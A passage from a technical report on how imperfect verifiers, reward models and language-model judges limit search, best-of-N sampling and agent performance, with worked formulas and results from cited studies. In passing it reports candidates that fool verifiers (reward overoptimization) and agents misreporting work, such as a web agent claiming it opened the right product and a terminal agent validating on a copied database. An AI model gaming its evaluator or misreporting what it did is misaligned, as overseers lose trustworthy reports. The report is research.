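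That share may overstate the evaluator's part in the failures. Sixteen completions for each of 64 candidates make 1,024 completions per step. If each completion had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, at least one candidate would still count as valid 64% of the time, and dropping it would count as the evaluator's error even though the candidate was nearly hopeless. Selection failures were most common where valid candidates were scarce, which fits this explanation but also fits the calculation above, in which a lone viable candidate is easy to lose.

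Yu and colleagues tried two remedies that rely less on the evaluator's step scores. The first chooses which candidates to keep at random, giving those with higher scores a higher probability. This raised the share of prunings that kept at least one valid candidate by 1.6 to 2.0 points on GSM8K, 2.8 to 6.1 on MATH, and 5.3 to 11.8 on the unfamiliar levels. The second completes each candidate once and has the same evaluator score the finished version. Using only that score gained 1.7 to 6.0 points, and combining it with the original step score generally gained less.

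On the harder problems, drawing candidates almost at random worked about as well as any other setting. If scores run from 0 to 1, the most random setting made a candidate with a perfect score only about 11% likelier to be drawn than one with a score of zero. This is weaker evidence about the evaluator than it seems, because the measure requires only one of the eight surviving candidates to be valid. If a quarter of the candidates are valid, eight random picks include at least one valid candidate 90% of the time. Yu and colleagues also measured these gains at individual pruning steps, not in the share of problems solved.

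All of these results concern mathematics, and the comparison with repeated sampling measures coverage, not an agent's success. Higher coverage at 32 attempts is useful only if something can pick out a correct attempt. Cinquin and colleagues tested methods in which a process reward model also had to choose the answer, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the generator on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, the better of two beam searches 71.9%, and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%, with no statistically significant difference between them. The tree searches generated considerably more text. Coverage over eight attempts was 79.8%, so the reward model often missed a correct solution even when it scored only finished ones.

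Methods that relied more heavily on the step scores did worse. Always following the top-scored step solved 71.6% of problems with six candidates per step and 71.2% with twenty, both significantly below best-of-8. Best-first search, which stopped at its first finished solution, solved only 46.0%.

### Small errors in a long output

Beam search is vulnerable to scoring errors partly because it always keeps the highest-scoring candidates. A sampler can instead choose actions at random in proportion to their scores, but *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proves that small errors can still accumulate.

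Rohatgi and colleagues want to sample from the generator's successful outputs while preserving their relative probabilities under the generator. This is easy with an exact value function. At each step, the sampler weights each action by the generator's probability for it times the value of the resulting trajectory. They then allow the evaluator's estimates to be too high or too low by a factor of at most 1 + ε.

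In the first example, the generator picks *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability at each of H steps, and an output succeeds if it contains no *c*. With k steps left, a trajectory without a *c* has a true value of (2/3)^k, and one with a *c* has a value of zero. The evaluator returns the true value, multiplied by 1 + ε if the trajectory ends in *a*.

With ε = 0.1, the sampler picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. Over 400 steps, it picks a about 209.5 times on average instead of 200. The standard deviation of that count is √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10, so the error shifts the average count by about one standard deviation. Over 1,600 steps, the shift is almost two standard deviations, because the shift grows in proportion to H while the standard deviation grows only with √H.

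Every output still succeeds, because the sampler never picks c. The error distorts only the mix of successful outputs, which matters to someone who wants varied ones. The example also makes the generous assumption that errors multiply the true value, so a hopeless trajectory, whose true value is zero, always scores zero. The evaluator in the shop example gave a wrong patch a score of 0.93, an error that this assumption rules out.

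In another of their examples, delayed scores do lower quality. Each step adds a 0 or a 1, more 1s earn a higher reward, and the ideal sampler picks 1 about 73% of the time. The evaluator's scores are accurate except that they leave out the newest action. Both options therefore get the same score, and the sampler picks 1 only half the time. The scores reflect each choice one step later, when a sampler that only moves forward can no longer change it. Software agents face a similar delay when an edit looks fine until the tests run.

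Beam search can fail even with an exact value function. In one example, each output has 20 binary steps. An output that starts with 1 always earns a reward of 1/512. An output that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten steps are all 0, and nothing otherwise, so a random completion earns 1/1,024 on average. Starting with 1 therefore has twice the value. A beam of up to 512 partial outputs drops everything that starts with 0 and ends with a reward of 1/512, while the ideal sampler earns the full reward at least a third of the time. As with the averaging rule tested in *Agent Alpha*, the scores measure the average outcome, although the goal is to find the best one. This failure with exact values counts against the claim that evaluator accuracy is what limits search.

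### Going back with VGB

Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm called VGB that can undo its own actions. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty trajectory.
2. With probability 1/2, stay put for this round. The proof needs this pause to ensure that the process settles down.
3. Otherwise, weight each possible next action by the generator's probability for it times the evaluator's score for the extended trajectory. Weight the option of undoing the last action by the score of the current trajectory.
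4. Pick one of these options at random in proportion to the weights.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, return the trajectory if it is finished. If it isn't, run the algorithm again.

With an exact evaluator, the weights of the next actions add up to the current trajectory's score, so VGB moves forward and back equally often. If the wrong edit in the shop example scores 0.7 but its continuations average 0.2, VGB undoes the edit with probability 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or 78%, whenever it moves from there. An inflated score adds the same weight to entering a branch as to leaving it, so the two effects cancel over many rounds.

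VGB's main guarantee requires an exact check of finished outputs and scores within a factor of 1 + ε everywhere else. Under these conditions, VGB can get as close as desired to the ideal distribution. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of rounds grows as H²(1 + ε)⁴, where H is the number of steps in a full trajectory. Scores that are off by a factor of two can therefore require up to 16 times as many rounds as exact scores, but they don't make the result less accurate. A run may end on an unfinished trajectory and have to be repeated, which brings the total number of moves to about H³. For a 20-step agent, that would be around 8,000 moves, ignoring constant factors.

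A second theorem does not require an exact final check and assumes only that errors are bounded on average over successful trajectories. The required computation then grows as H⁵, and the theorem guarantees only that most successful outputs keep a reasonable share of their ideal probability. A small absolute error is not enough for either result. Suppose only one sequence of 40 binary choices is correct. An evaluator that returns zero for the first 20 steps is off by at most about one in a million at those steps, but it gives no guidance for half the task.

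Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB with trained value functions against a sampler that only moves forward. On the a, b, c task, VGB stayed closer to the ideal distribution, and its advantage grew with length. On a task designed to delay the useful scores, it found successful outputs faster. When the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote Python test cases, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of their lengths from 92.2 to 69.8, but made little difference to the types of object they used or how many were distinct. Most of these benefits required extra computation. All the tasks involve generating text, where going back only means deleting a few symbols.

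### Step scoring in a software agent

Software agents usually work inside Docker containers, isolated computing environments that are hard to restore reliably to an earlier state. Background processes can break, and replaying the commands, as Koh and colleagues' web agent did, may lead to a different state. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) made backtracking possible by saving versions of the code in a tree, but it introduced tree search, written feedback and a final debate together, so its results don't isolate the effect of the scores.

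The agent in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* never backtracks. It uses one-step lookahead, in which a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B generator proposes four commands at each step and a critic picks one. The critic is a value function that scores commands before the agent runs them. It is based on Llama-3.1-70B and was trained on 80,000 successful and failed trajectories.

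The agent attempted 50 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in Python projects. If an attempt ended without a submitted patch, the agent started over, up to ten times. When there were several attempts, the critic also chose which finished attempt to submit.

| Attempts | Without lookahead | With lookahead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.8% | 32.4% | 9.6 points |
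| Best of 5 | 32.27% | 39.95% | 7.7 points |
| Best of 10 | 37.6% | 44.07% | 6.5 points |

Scoring each step clearly helped, raising the success rate from 22.8% to 32.4%. The standard errors for single attempts were about one percentage point over ten repeated runs, though they don't include the uncertainty from using only 50 tasks. Small improvements in each step compound over an attempt. If each attempt took 30 steps and any bad step made the attempt fail, the share of sound steps would need to rise only from 95.2% to 96.3% to produce this gain.

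The team also changed the critic's base model but kept the generator and search fixed. Without restarts, even a weak critic helped: the agent solved 16.2% of tasks with no critic, 20.2% with a critic based on a 7-billion-parameter model, 21.0% with an 8-billion one, 22.8% with a 72-billion one, and 26.8% with a 70-billion one. The gap between the two large critics may partly reflect tuning, because the team chose the training settings for the best critic and reused them for the others.

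In the table, the benefit of lookahead shrinks as the number of attempts grows. Coverage followed the same pattern in the runs with restarts, where lookahead's advantage fell from 9.4 points at five attempts to 8.0 at fifteen. Without restarts, however, it grew from 12.8 to 16.0 points. Each task is worth two points, so neither trend is reliable.

Lookahead still led at fifteen attempts, whereas beam search with the outcome value model had lost its lead on MATH by four. The most likely reason is that the software agent's attempts are independent, so a bad choice in one doesn't affect the others. In beam search, one bad pruning step can remove every partial solution that would have led to a correct answer. The software agent can also repair a bad edit after a test fails. These explanations are inferences, because the two studies also differed in their models, tasks and evaluators.

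The critic also helped a generator whose trajectories it had never been trained on. When GPT-4o proposed the commands, lookahead raised the success rate of single attempts from 22.0% to 29.2%. The share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts rose only from 46% to 48%, so most of the benefit came from solving the same tasks more reliably.

With critics that discounted later rewards more steeply, the agent produced shorter trajectories and solved fewer tasks, because it tended to skip steps such as reproducing the bug or running tests.

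Success levelled off at eight candidate commands per step. Lookahead also raised the critic's average score for failed attempts. This is the effect that Joo and Klabjan describe, in which choosing the highest score favours candidates that the evaluator overrates. The team expects that a more robust critic would need several rounds of retraining on the misleading trajectories that the search finds.

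## Why false positives multiply as search widens

More attempts raise both the chance that an agent writes a correct patch and the chance that its evaluator accepts a wrong one. The agent produces more wrong patches, so at least one is more likely to pass. It also finishes easy tasks early, so later attempts go to hard ones, where a patch that passes is probably wrong. And an agent that submits its top-scored patch tends to pick one that the evaluator scored too high. Only this last effect can reduce the number of tasks the agent solves, because the other two add wrong answers without replacing correct ones.

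### Some wrong patch eventually passes

Let f be the tests' false-positive rate. If the generator writes n wrong patches for a task and each passes independently with probability f, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 0.02, the chance of accepting at least one wrong patch is 2% for one wrong patch, 18% for ten and 87% for a hundred. The visible tests in the shop example accepted 20% of wrong patches, so with ten wrong patches the chance is 89%.

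The formula overstates how often the agent submits a wrong patch, because the agent may find a correct one first. Iyengar bounds how much false positives can lower the success rate, compared with a verifier that accepts the same correct candidates but no wrong ones. If each candidate is correct with probability p, the difference after N attempts is at most N × f × (1 − p). With f = 0.02 and five attempts, that is at most 10 percentage points. A narrow search can therefore do nearly as well with tests that accept some wrong patches as with tests that accept none.

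An average f can also mislead, because the formula needs the rate for the specific task. Suppose the tests catch every wrong patch on 98% of tasks and none on the remaining 2%. The average is again 0.02, but the chance of accepting a wrong patch stays at 2% whether the search produces one wrong patch or a hundred. Real test suites lie between this extreme and a uniform rate across tasks. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs written for CodeContests, a set of competition problems, against the public tests. The false-positive rate was zero on most problems and much higher on a long tail of others.

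### Easy tasks finish early

Suppose the agent submits the first patch that passes. One attempt produces an accepted correct patch with probability pt, where t is the true-positive rate, and an accepted wrong patch with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted patches that are correct is therefore

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so on a given task, a patch that passes on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. A pass multiplies the odds of correctness by t/f, which is nine when t = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

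Over a set of tasks, however, accepted answers do get worse as the number of attempts grows. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with p = 0.3, and half are hard, with p = 0.02, and the verifier has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 on both. Precision is 79% on the easy tasks and 16% on the hard ones. The verifier accepts 34% of attempts at easy tasks and 11.6% of attempts at hard ones, so the easy tasks finish sooner. The table gives the results as percentages of all tasks.

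| Attempts allowed | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 77.2 | +6.0 |
| 2 | 24.1 | 15.0 | 60.9 | +9.1 |
| 4 | 35.2 | 24.8 | 40.0 | +10.4 |
| 10 | 44.6 | 40.1 | 15.4 | +4.5 |
| 20 | 46.8 | 48.9 | 4.3 | −2.1 |
| Unlimited | 47.5 | 52.5 | 0 | −5.1 |

A patch that passes on the first attempt is correct 63% of the time, compared with 27% for one that passes on the tenth. After nine rejections, only 7% of the unfinished tasks are easy. If a wrong answer is as harmful as a correct one is useful, the agent should give up after four attempts, and letting it make sixteen or more does more harm than good.

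The best stopping point depends heavily on how much harm a wrong answer does. If the harm is more than 1.7 times the benefit of a correct answer, even a single attempt does more harm than good on average. If it is less than about 18% of that benefit, every further attempt is worth making, even on hard tasks.

With the same verifier, an agent that could recognise the hard tasks would do much better than one with a fixed limit. By skipping them and persisting with the easy ones, it would get 39.7% of all tasks right and 10.3% wrong, a net value of +29.4. Repeated rejections are some evidence that a task is hard, but this evidence builds slowly because the verifier also rejects most attempts at easy tasks.

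Real tasks differ this much in difficulty. In Iyengar's data, the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds in 27% of its attempts at MATH problems on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them at least once. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### But more answers are correct

An obvious objection is that correct answers in the table more than triple, from 14.4% to 47.5%. Why stop at four attempts?

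On a benchmark that counts only solved tasks, there is no reason to stop. Iyengar proves that the chance of submitting a correct answer after N attempts at a task is

precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt. This never falls as N grows. The proof assumes that attempts are independent given the task and that the agent picks among accepted candidates without ranking them.

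The objection therefore holds when a wrong answer is no worse than no answer and the extra computation costs little. A benchmark that scores both as zero fits this description. In the online shop, a wrong answer can be worse than none, because someone will at least notice a crash, while a page that silently shows a rating of zero may stay up for months. Reviewing bad patches also takes developers' time, even if they catch every one.

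Even where the objection holds, the evaluator limits results more as search widens. In the example, a single attempt with no verifier solves 16% of tasks. With four attempts, an oracle would raise this to 41.9%, while the verifier raises it to 35.2%, which is 74% of the oracle's gain. With unlimited attempts, the oracle reaches 100%, but the verifier achieves only 38% of the oracle's gain. Iyengar reports a similar gap with a real selector. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rises to 98% with enough samples, while a majority vote over the same samples stays near 43%.

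### Weak models and leaky tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured these effects with real unit tests. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python exercises with a few tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests to the same exercises. The team used the original tests as the verifier and the extended ones as the ground truth for correctness. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program selected them but also rounded each one down to an integer, an error the original tests missed because they contained only integers.

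The team collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise from each model. They then calculated precision, the share of passing programs that were correct, which is also the success rate a model would reach with unlimited attempts. Weaker models had lower precision, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Even with unlimited attempts, some models would have a lower success rate than GPT-4o has with one. Exercises with poor tests account for much of the gap. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP exercises, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

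Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of *passing* programs that are wrong. This report uses it for the share of *wrong* programs that pass, which reverses the trend. Iyengar calculated this second rate from the same HumanEval data and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model's wrong programs are probably almost correct, while a weak model's often fail the first test.

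Both trends can hold at once because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose 10% of the weak model's programs and 85% of the strong model's are correct, and the tests accept every correct program. With these false-positive rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. A false-positive rate measured with one generator may therefore be very inaccurate for its successor.

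For verifiers that return a score, the increase seems to come mostly from calibration. Iyengar compared two Llama models of different sizes under 19 reward models. With a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller one's under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only nine, about as many as chance would produce. This adjustment isn't possible with a fixed set of unit tests, which has no threshold.

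To find the best number of attempts, Stroebl and colleagues shuffled each model's 200 HumanEval programs a thousand times and simulated an agent that submits the first to pass. A correct program earned 1 point, and the penalty for a wrong one was set at 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. The best number was often below ten, even though the attempts themselves were not penalized. With a 4-point penalty, it was at most five for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, and with high enough penalties it was zero. For the Code Llama and Command families, however, the share of wrong programs rose slowly with the number of attempts, so the best number was much higher when the penalty was small. The team found no explanation for the difference.

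Extra attempts don't always do much harm, even when the best number of attempts is low. For Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues estimate that 58% of HumanEval exercises are easy, with an 87% solve rate, and the rest are hard, with a 13% solve rate. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If an accepted wrong program subtracts as much value as a correct one adds, the formulas above give a maximum net value of 47 points per 100 exercises, after two attempts. Unlimited attempts still give 43. If a wrong program subtracts twice as much as a correct one adds, the net value falls from 34 points after one attempt to 15 with unlimited attempts.

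These are short exercises with human-written tests that almost never reject a correct program. Agents often have to write their own tests, which can accept incorrect programs or reject correct ones.

### The top score favours overrated candidates

An agent that ranks its candidates has a further problem, because the top score usually owes something to a lucky error. If quality and score are jointly normal, the expected gain in quality from picking the top score is

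gain = ρ × σ × m_N

Here ρ is the correlation between score and quality, σ is the standard deviation of quality, and m_N is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal numbers. The value of m_N is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. An evaluator with ρ = 0.5 that picks from a hundred candidates gains about 1.25 standard deviations in quality, about as much as a perfect evaluator gains from six.

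Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive how much of a high score is real. If the errors are normal and independent of quality, the expected quality of a candidate is above average by a fixed fraction of the amount by which its score is above average:

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When quality and evaluator error have equal variance, error accounts for, on average, half of the margin by which a high score exceeds the mean. If quality has a standard deviation of one, the best-scoring of a hundred candidates scores about 3.5 points above average, but its quality is only about 1.8 points above average. With more candidates, the winner's score overstates its quality by more, but its quality also rises. Normally distributed errors of this kind therefore make search less efficient but never counterproductive.

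Occasional huge errors can make a wider search select worse candidates. Suppose an evaluator measures quality perfectly except that, for 1% of candidates, a glitch adds ten points to the score. With ten candidates there is usually no glitch, and the top-scoring candidate is on average 1.39 standard deviations better than a typical one. With a hundred there is usually at least one glitch, and the average advantage drops to 1.09. The perfect prediction error of 0.0 in *AIRA_2*'s chatbot contest was a glitch of this kind.

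Errors are heavy-tailed when even very large ones remain fairly common. If quality is normally distributed and the errors are heavy-tailed enough, the gain from selecting the highest-scoring candidate shrinks toward zero as the number of candidates, N, grows. The top score then comes almost entirely from a very large error, so the selected candidate is little better on average than a random attempt.

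When an answer is simply right or wrong, the result can be worse than random. Best-of-N then depends on whether the highest score among the correct answers beats the highest score among the wrong ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this contest. Let correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. If μ_c > μ_w, a second candidate helps. But if the wrong answers are more spread out (σ_w > σ_c), success eventually falls to zero, because the extreme scores increasingly belong to wrong answers. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

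n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

n* is extremely sensitive to the spread of wrong answers' scores. Suppose correct answers score one point higher than wrong ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, the evaluator's pairwise accuracy is 73% and n* is about 3,000. If that standard deviation is 1.4 instead, pairwise accuracy drops only to 72%, but n* drops to about 23.

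Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in real scores. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator, covering mathematics and code. Correct answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores were often more spread out, and in some settings success peaked and then declined.

The proposed stopping rule needs no correctness labels. After at least 32 candidates, it fits two normal curves to the scores and assumes that the curve with the higher mean represents the correct answers. It stops sampling if the lower-scoring curve is wider and the number of candidates has passed the estimated n*. With a reward model that was especially prone to decline, the rule raised accuracy and saved computation on the problems where decline occurred, but it didn't raise accuracy on the others. It would mistake wrong answers for correct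 ones on problems where the wrong answers score higher on average.

### Early reports of decline

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues found that performance with a six-billion-parameter verifier improved as the number of candidate solutions per problem increased to 400, then began to fall. They attributed the decline to solutions that fool the verifier. Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the answer helped, and with 100 candidates, letting only the top three to five vote worked best.

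A year later, Gao and colleagues measured the whole curve. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and selected the best of up to 60,000 responses with the smaller models. Quality, as the large model scored it, followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of log N − (N − 1)/N, a standard measure of how far selection shifts the generator's output. R rises, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls. Larger reward models and more training comparisons generally gave better results. Since normal errors can't produce a decline, the smaller models' errors must have had some other form.

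*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of training data to this account. If the evaluator learns from M pairwise comparisons and K is the square of Gao and colleagues' d, the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The formula fitted the paper's experiments well, with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For best-of-N, K grows like log N, so the number of candidates worth drawing can grow at most roughly in proportion to M. The returns from more comparisons are small. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by about 41%.

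### What small searches can't reveal

The precision formula can also give the limit of best-of-N. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's score moves into the range that only the very strictest thresholds accept. What matters there is how many correct candidates such thresholds accept for each wrong one, allowing for how common each kind is. This is the ratio t/f for very strict thresholds, or the slope of the ROC curve near the origin. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a single task, the success rate approaches

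slope × p / (slope × p + 1 − p)

With p = 0.2, a slope of 9 gives a limit of 69%, and a limit of 90% requires a slope of 36. With p = 0.02, that 90% limit requires a slope of 441, so a weak generator needs a far more selective evaluator to reach the same limit. The limit is 100% if some correct candidates outscore every wrong one. It is zero if the slope is zero, which happens when scores are normally distributed and more spread out for wrong answers than for correct ones.

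The success rate of best-of-N can fall as N grows only if the evaluator's ROC curve isn't concave, meaning that in some range of scores, higher-scoring answers are less likely to be correct. With a weak evaluator that doesn't have this defect, the success rate levels off early but doesn't fall.

Small searches reveal little about the limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any evaluator whose limit is below 100%, there are other evaluators that give almost identical results up to any chosen number of candidates, but whose success rates then go to 0% or to 100%. A score that one candidate in a million receives won't affect a trial with ten candidates, but it will decide the outcome with a hundred million. Assuming that the curve is concave rules out a decline, but the limit could still be anywhere from the current success rate to 100%.

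The same problem appeared in practice. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers had nearly the same success rate with up to three candidates and then diverged. Over the full GSM8K test set, verifiers based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B did equally well with few samples, but a gap opened as the number of samples grew. Someone who compared the two using only a few samples would have had no reason to choose the larger one.

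Dorner and colleagues also compared best-of-N with rejection sampling, which draws answers one at a time and stops at the first whose score passes a threshold. If the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-N for the same average number of samples, and both methods approach the same limit, set by the evaluator, as the number of samples grows. On GSM8K and MATH-500, rejection sampling did better at small budgets, but its advantage vanished at larger ones.

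### How strict should the evaluator be?

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) examines how far an imperfect verifier falls short of a perfect one when there is a limit on how much selection may change the generator's output. The paper calls this limit coverage, which is different from pass@N. At the tightest limit, β = 1, the agent has to return the generator's answers in their original proportions. With a perfect verifier, a generator that is correct 20% of the time could reach 60% success at β = 2 and 100% at β = 5.

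As the limit loosens, the shortfall of the imperfect verifier first grows, because the perfect verifier benefits more from the extra freedom. It may then shrink if the imperfect verifier is accurate enough, and after that it stays constant. When the limit no longer binds and the agent submits the first accepted answer, the shortfall is

(1 − p) × (1 − pJ/s)

where J = t − f, known as Youden's index, and s is again the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt. In the worked example, this gives 21 points on the easy tasks and 84 on the hard ones, in agreement with the precision formula.

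Verifiers with the same J can perform very differently when correct answers are rare, because the formula also contains s. For example, a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 and another with t = 0.81 and f = 0.01 both have J = 0.8. On a hard task with p = 0.02, 16% of the answers the first one accepts are correct, compared with 62% for the second. The second verifier is the better choice if attempts take little compute, even though it rejects more correct answers and needs about 38 attempts per accepted answer instead of nine.

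Requiring a minimum verifier rating is a bad choice when there is only one attempt. Iyengar tested this on 492 SWE-bench Verified issues, using a software agent and a language-model verifier that rated its patches for correctness. With one attempt per issue, requiring a rating of at least 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent lost correct patches and had nothing to replace them with. Iyengar's planning method, which estimates the verifier's error rates from a small labelled sample, used no threshold with one attempt, a lenient one with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

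With two or more attempts, submitting the top-rated patch did better than using any of the thresholds, so the danger in ranking does not always appear within the 16 attempts tested. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest combined score from many weak verifiers also did better than using accept-or-reject judges, solving 86% to 93% of problems compared with about 81%. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it solved about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% solved with a single call to a judge.

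### Checking the same candidate again

A majority vote over repeated checks removes a judge's random mistakes but can reinforce the ones that recur. Iyengar works out when repetition helps. Let T_1 and F_1 be the true- and false-positive rates with one call, and T_k and F_k the rates for a majority of k calls. The precision formula depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so k calls lower the ceiling on a task exactly when

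F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

Repetition hurts when it increases the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones, so a higher false-positive rate alone isn't enough to make it harmful.

In Iyengar's example, 40% of the candidates are correct. The judge always accepts 90% of the correct answers and never accepts the other 10%. Among the wrong answers, 60% are persuasive, and the judge accepts these on three calls out of four. It accepts the other wrong answers on one call in twenty. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, and the ceiling is 0.561. With a majority vote over three calls, the judge accepts persuasive wrong answers 84% of the time, and the ceiling drops to 0.541. With unlimited calls, it always accepts them, and the ceiling is 0.500. Extra calls don't raise the acceptance rate for correct answers because the judge's verdict on each one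 never changes.

If the wrong answers stay the same but the judge accepts each correct answer on 60% of calls, repetition again raises the false-positive rate from 47% to 60%, but also raises the true-positive rate from 60% to 100%. The ceiling rises from 0.460 to 0.526.

Both patterns appear with real judges. Iyengar took eight language-model judges, picked one at random for each call, and compared a single call with a majority vote of nine calls on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, the majority vote raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by the larger factor, and the ceiling fell on 61% of the problems. However, the average ceiling barely moved and success changed by at most 0.3 points, so the main drawback was eight wasted calls per answer. A third of all the wrong answers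 were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so using several models didn't remove the shared mistakes.

On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with sixteen and 4.8 with sixty-four. The extra checks helped more in wider searches, where there were more wrong answers to reject.

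## Language-model judges as guides for terminal, computer-use and research agents

A language-model judge is the easiest evaluator to set up because it needs no tests or training labels, only a prompt with the task, the record of the attempt and scoring instructions. The judge writes out its reasoning and then gives a numerical score. Useful evidence can be lost at several points in this process.

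The record of an agent's run often doesn't fit in the judge's prompt, so judges work from summaries, the last few screenshots or only the final page. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 such records from a research agent, which answers questions by searching the web and reading files. The records averaged 8.2 million tokens (words or parts of words).

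Much of the record is also the agent's own commentary, which can be wrong. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) describes a web agent that had to open the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened one from the first row and wrote that it was the right product, and the judge agreed. Some evidence never enters the record at all. For example, a screenshot can show that a settings window closed but not whether the setting changed.

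The final score also loses detail, since two plausible attempts may both get a 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. When a judge compares two attempts in one prompt, the order in which they appear can affect the scores.

### Scores between the whole numbers

Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. An ordinary judge reports the most probable score and discards the rest. Kwok and colleagues instead take the average over the whole distribution:

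R(x, τ) = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) φ(v_g)

Here x is the task, τ the trajectory, v_g a possible score and φ(v_g) its numerical value. The formula also averages over C criteria and K repeated evaluations. Suppose the judge gives the wrong patch in the shop example a 5 with probability 60% and a 4 with probability 40%, while for the correct patch the probabilities are 90% and 10%. An ordinary judge, which reports only the most likely score, gives both patches a 5, but the probability-weighted average is 4.6 for the wrong patch and 4.9 for the correct one.

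One of the test tasks, query-optimize, asks the agent to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful trajectory, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs directly. In the failed one, it gave up waiting, copied the database, added indexes to the copy and ran the original query there. That comparison proved nothing about the real database. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, noticed the flaw but described it as minor. Kwok and colleagues scored the pair 100 times with each method:

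| Scoring method | Correct one higher | Tie | Wrong one higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking the 88 ties at random would select the correct trajectory 56 times in 100, so the finer scores add 13 to 21 correct choices.

The gain on typical pairs is probably smaller. Kwok and colleagues measured pairwise accuracy on trajectories from Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Finer scores raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. However, they count a pair as correct only if the correct trajectory scores higher, so a tie counts as a miss. In best-of-N, a tie between a correct and an incorrect candidate still leaves an even chance of submitting the correct one.

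In a second experiment, the team had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of each pair and passed the analysis to Gemini for scoring, because GPT-5.5 doesn't reveal its token probabilities. GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores were right on 74.9% of pairs and tied on 10.9%. The combined method was right on 80.1% and never tied. Breaking GPT-5.5's ties at random would bring it to 80.4%, so the finer scores did no better than chance at separating the tied pairs.

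### What averaging can't remove

Averaging K evaluations divides the variance of the random error by K but, like Iyengar's majority votes, it doesn't correct a consistent preference for the wrong trajectory. On Terminal-Bench V2, sixteen evaluations raised pairwise accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. If every pair were equally hard and all errors were independent, accuracy would have risen above 99%. The judge therefore seems to consistently prefer the wrong trajectory on roughly a fifth of pairs.

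Scoring separate criteria can reduce the part of this bias that comes from the prompt. Kwok and colleagues ask a model whether the trajectory meets every requirement, whether its output has the expected form, and whether the logs show errors. Each criterion alone was 75.2% to 76.4% accurate, and averaging all three raised accuracy to 78.3%. But all three scores come from the same model reading the same record, so they share any mistake caused by evidence missing from that record.

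### Picking a winner from many candidates

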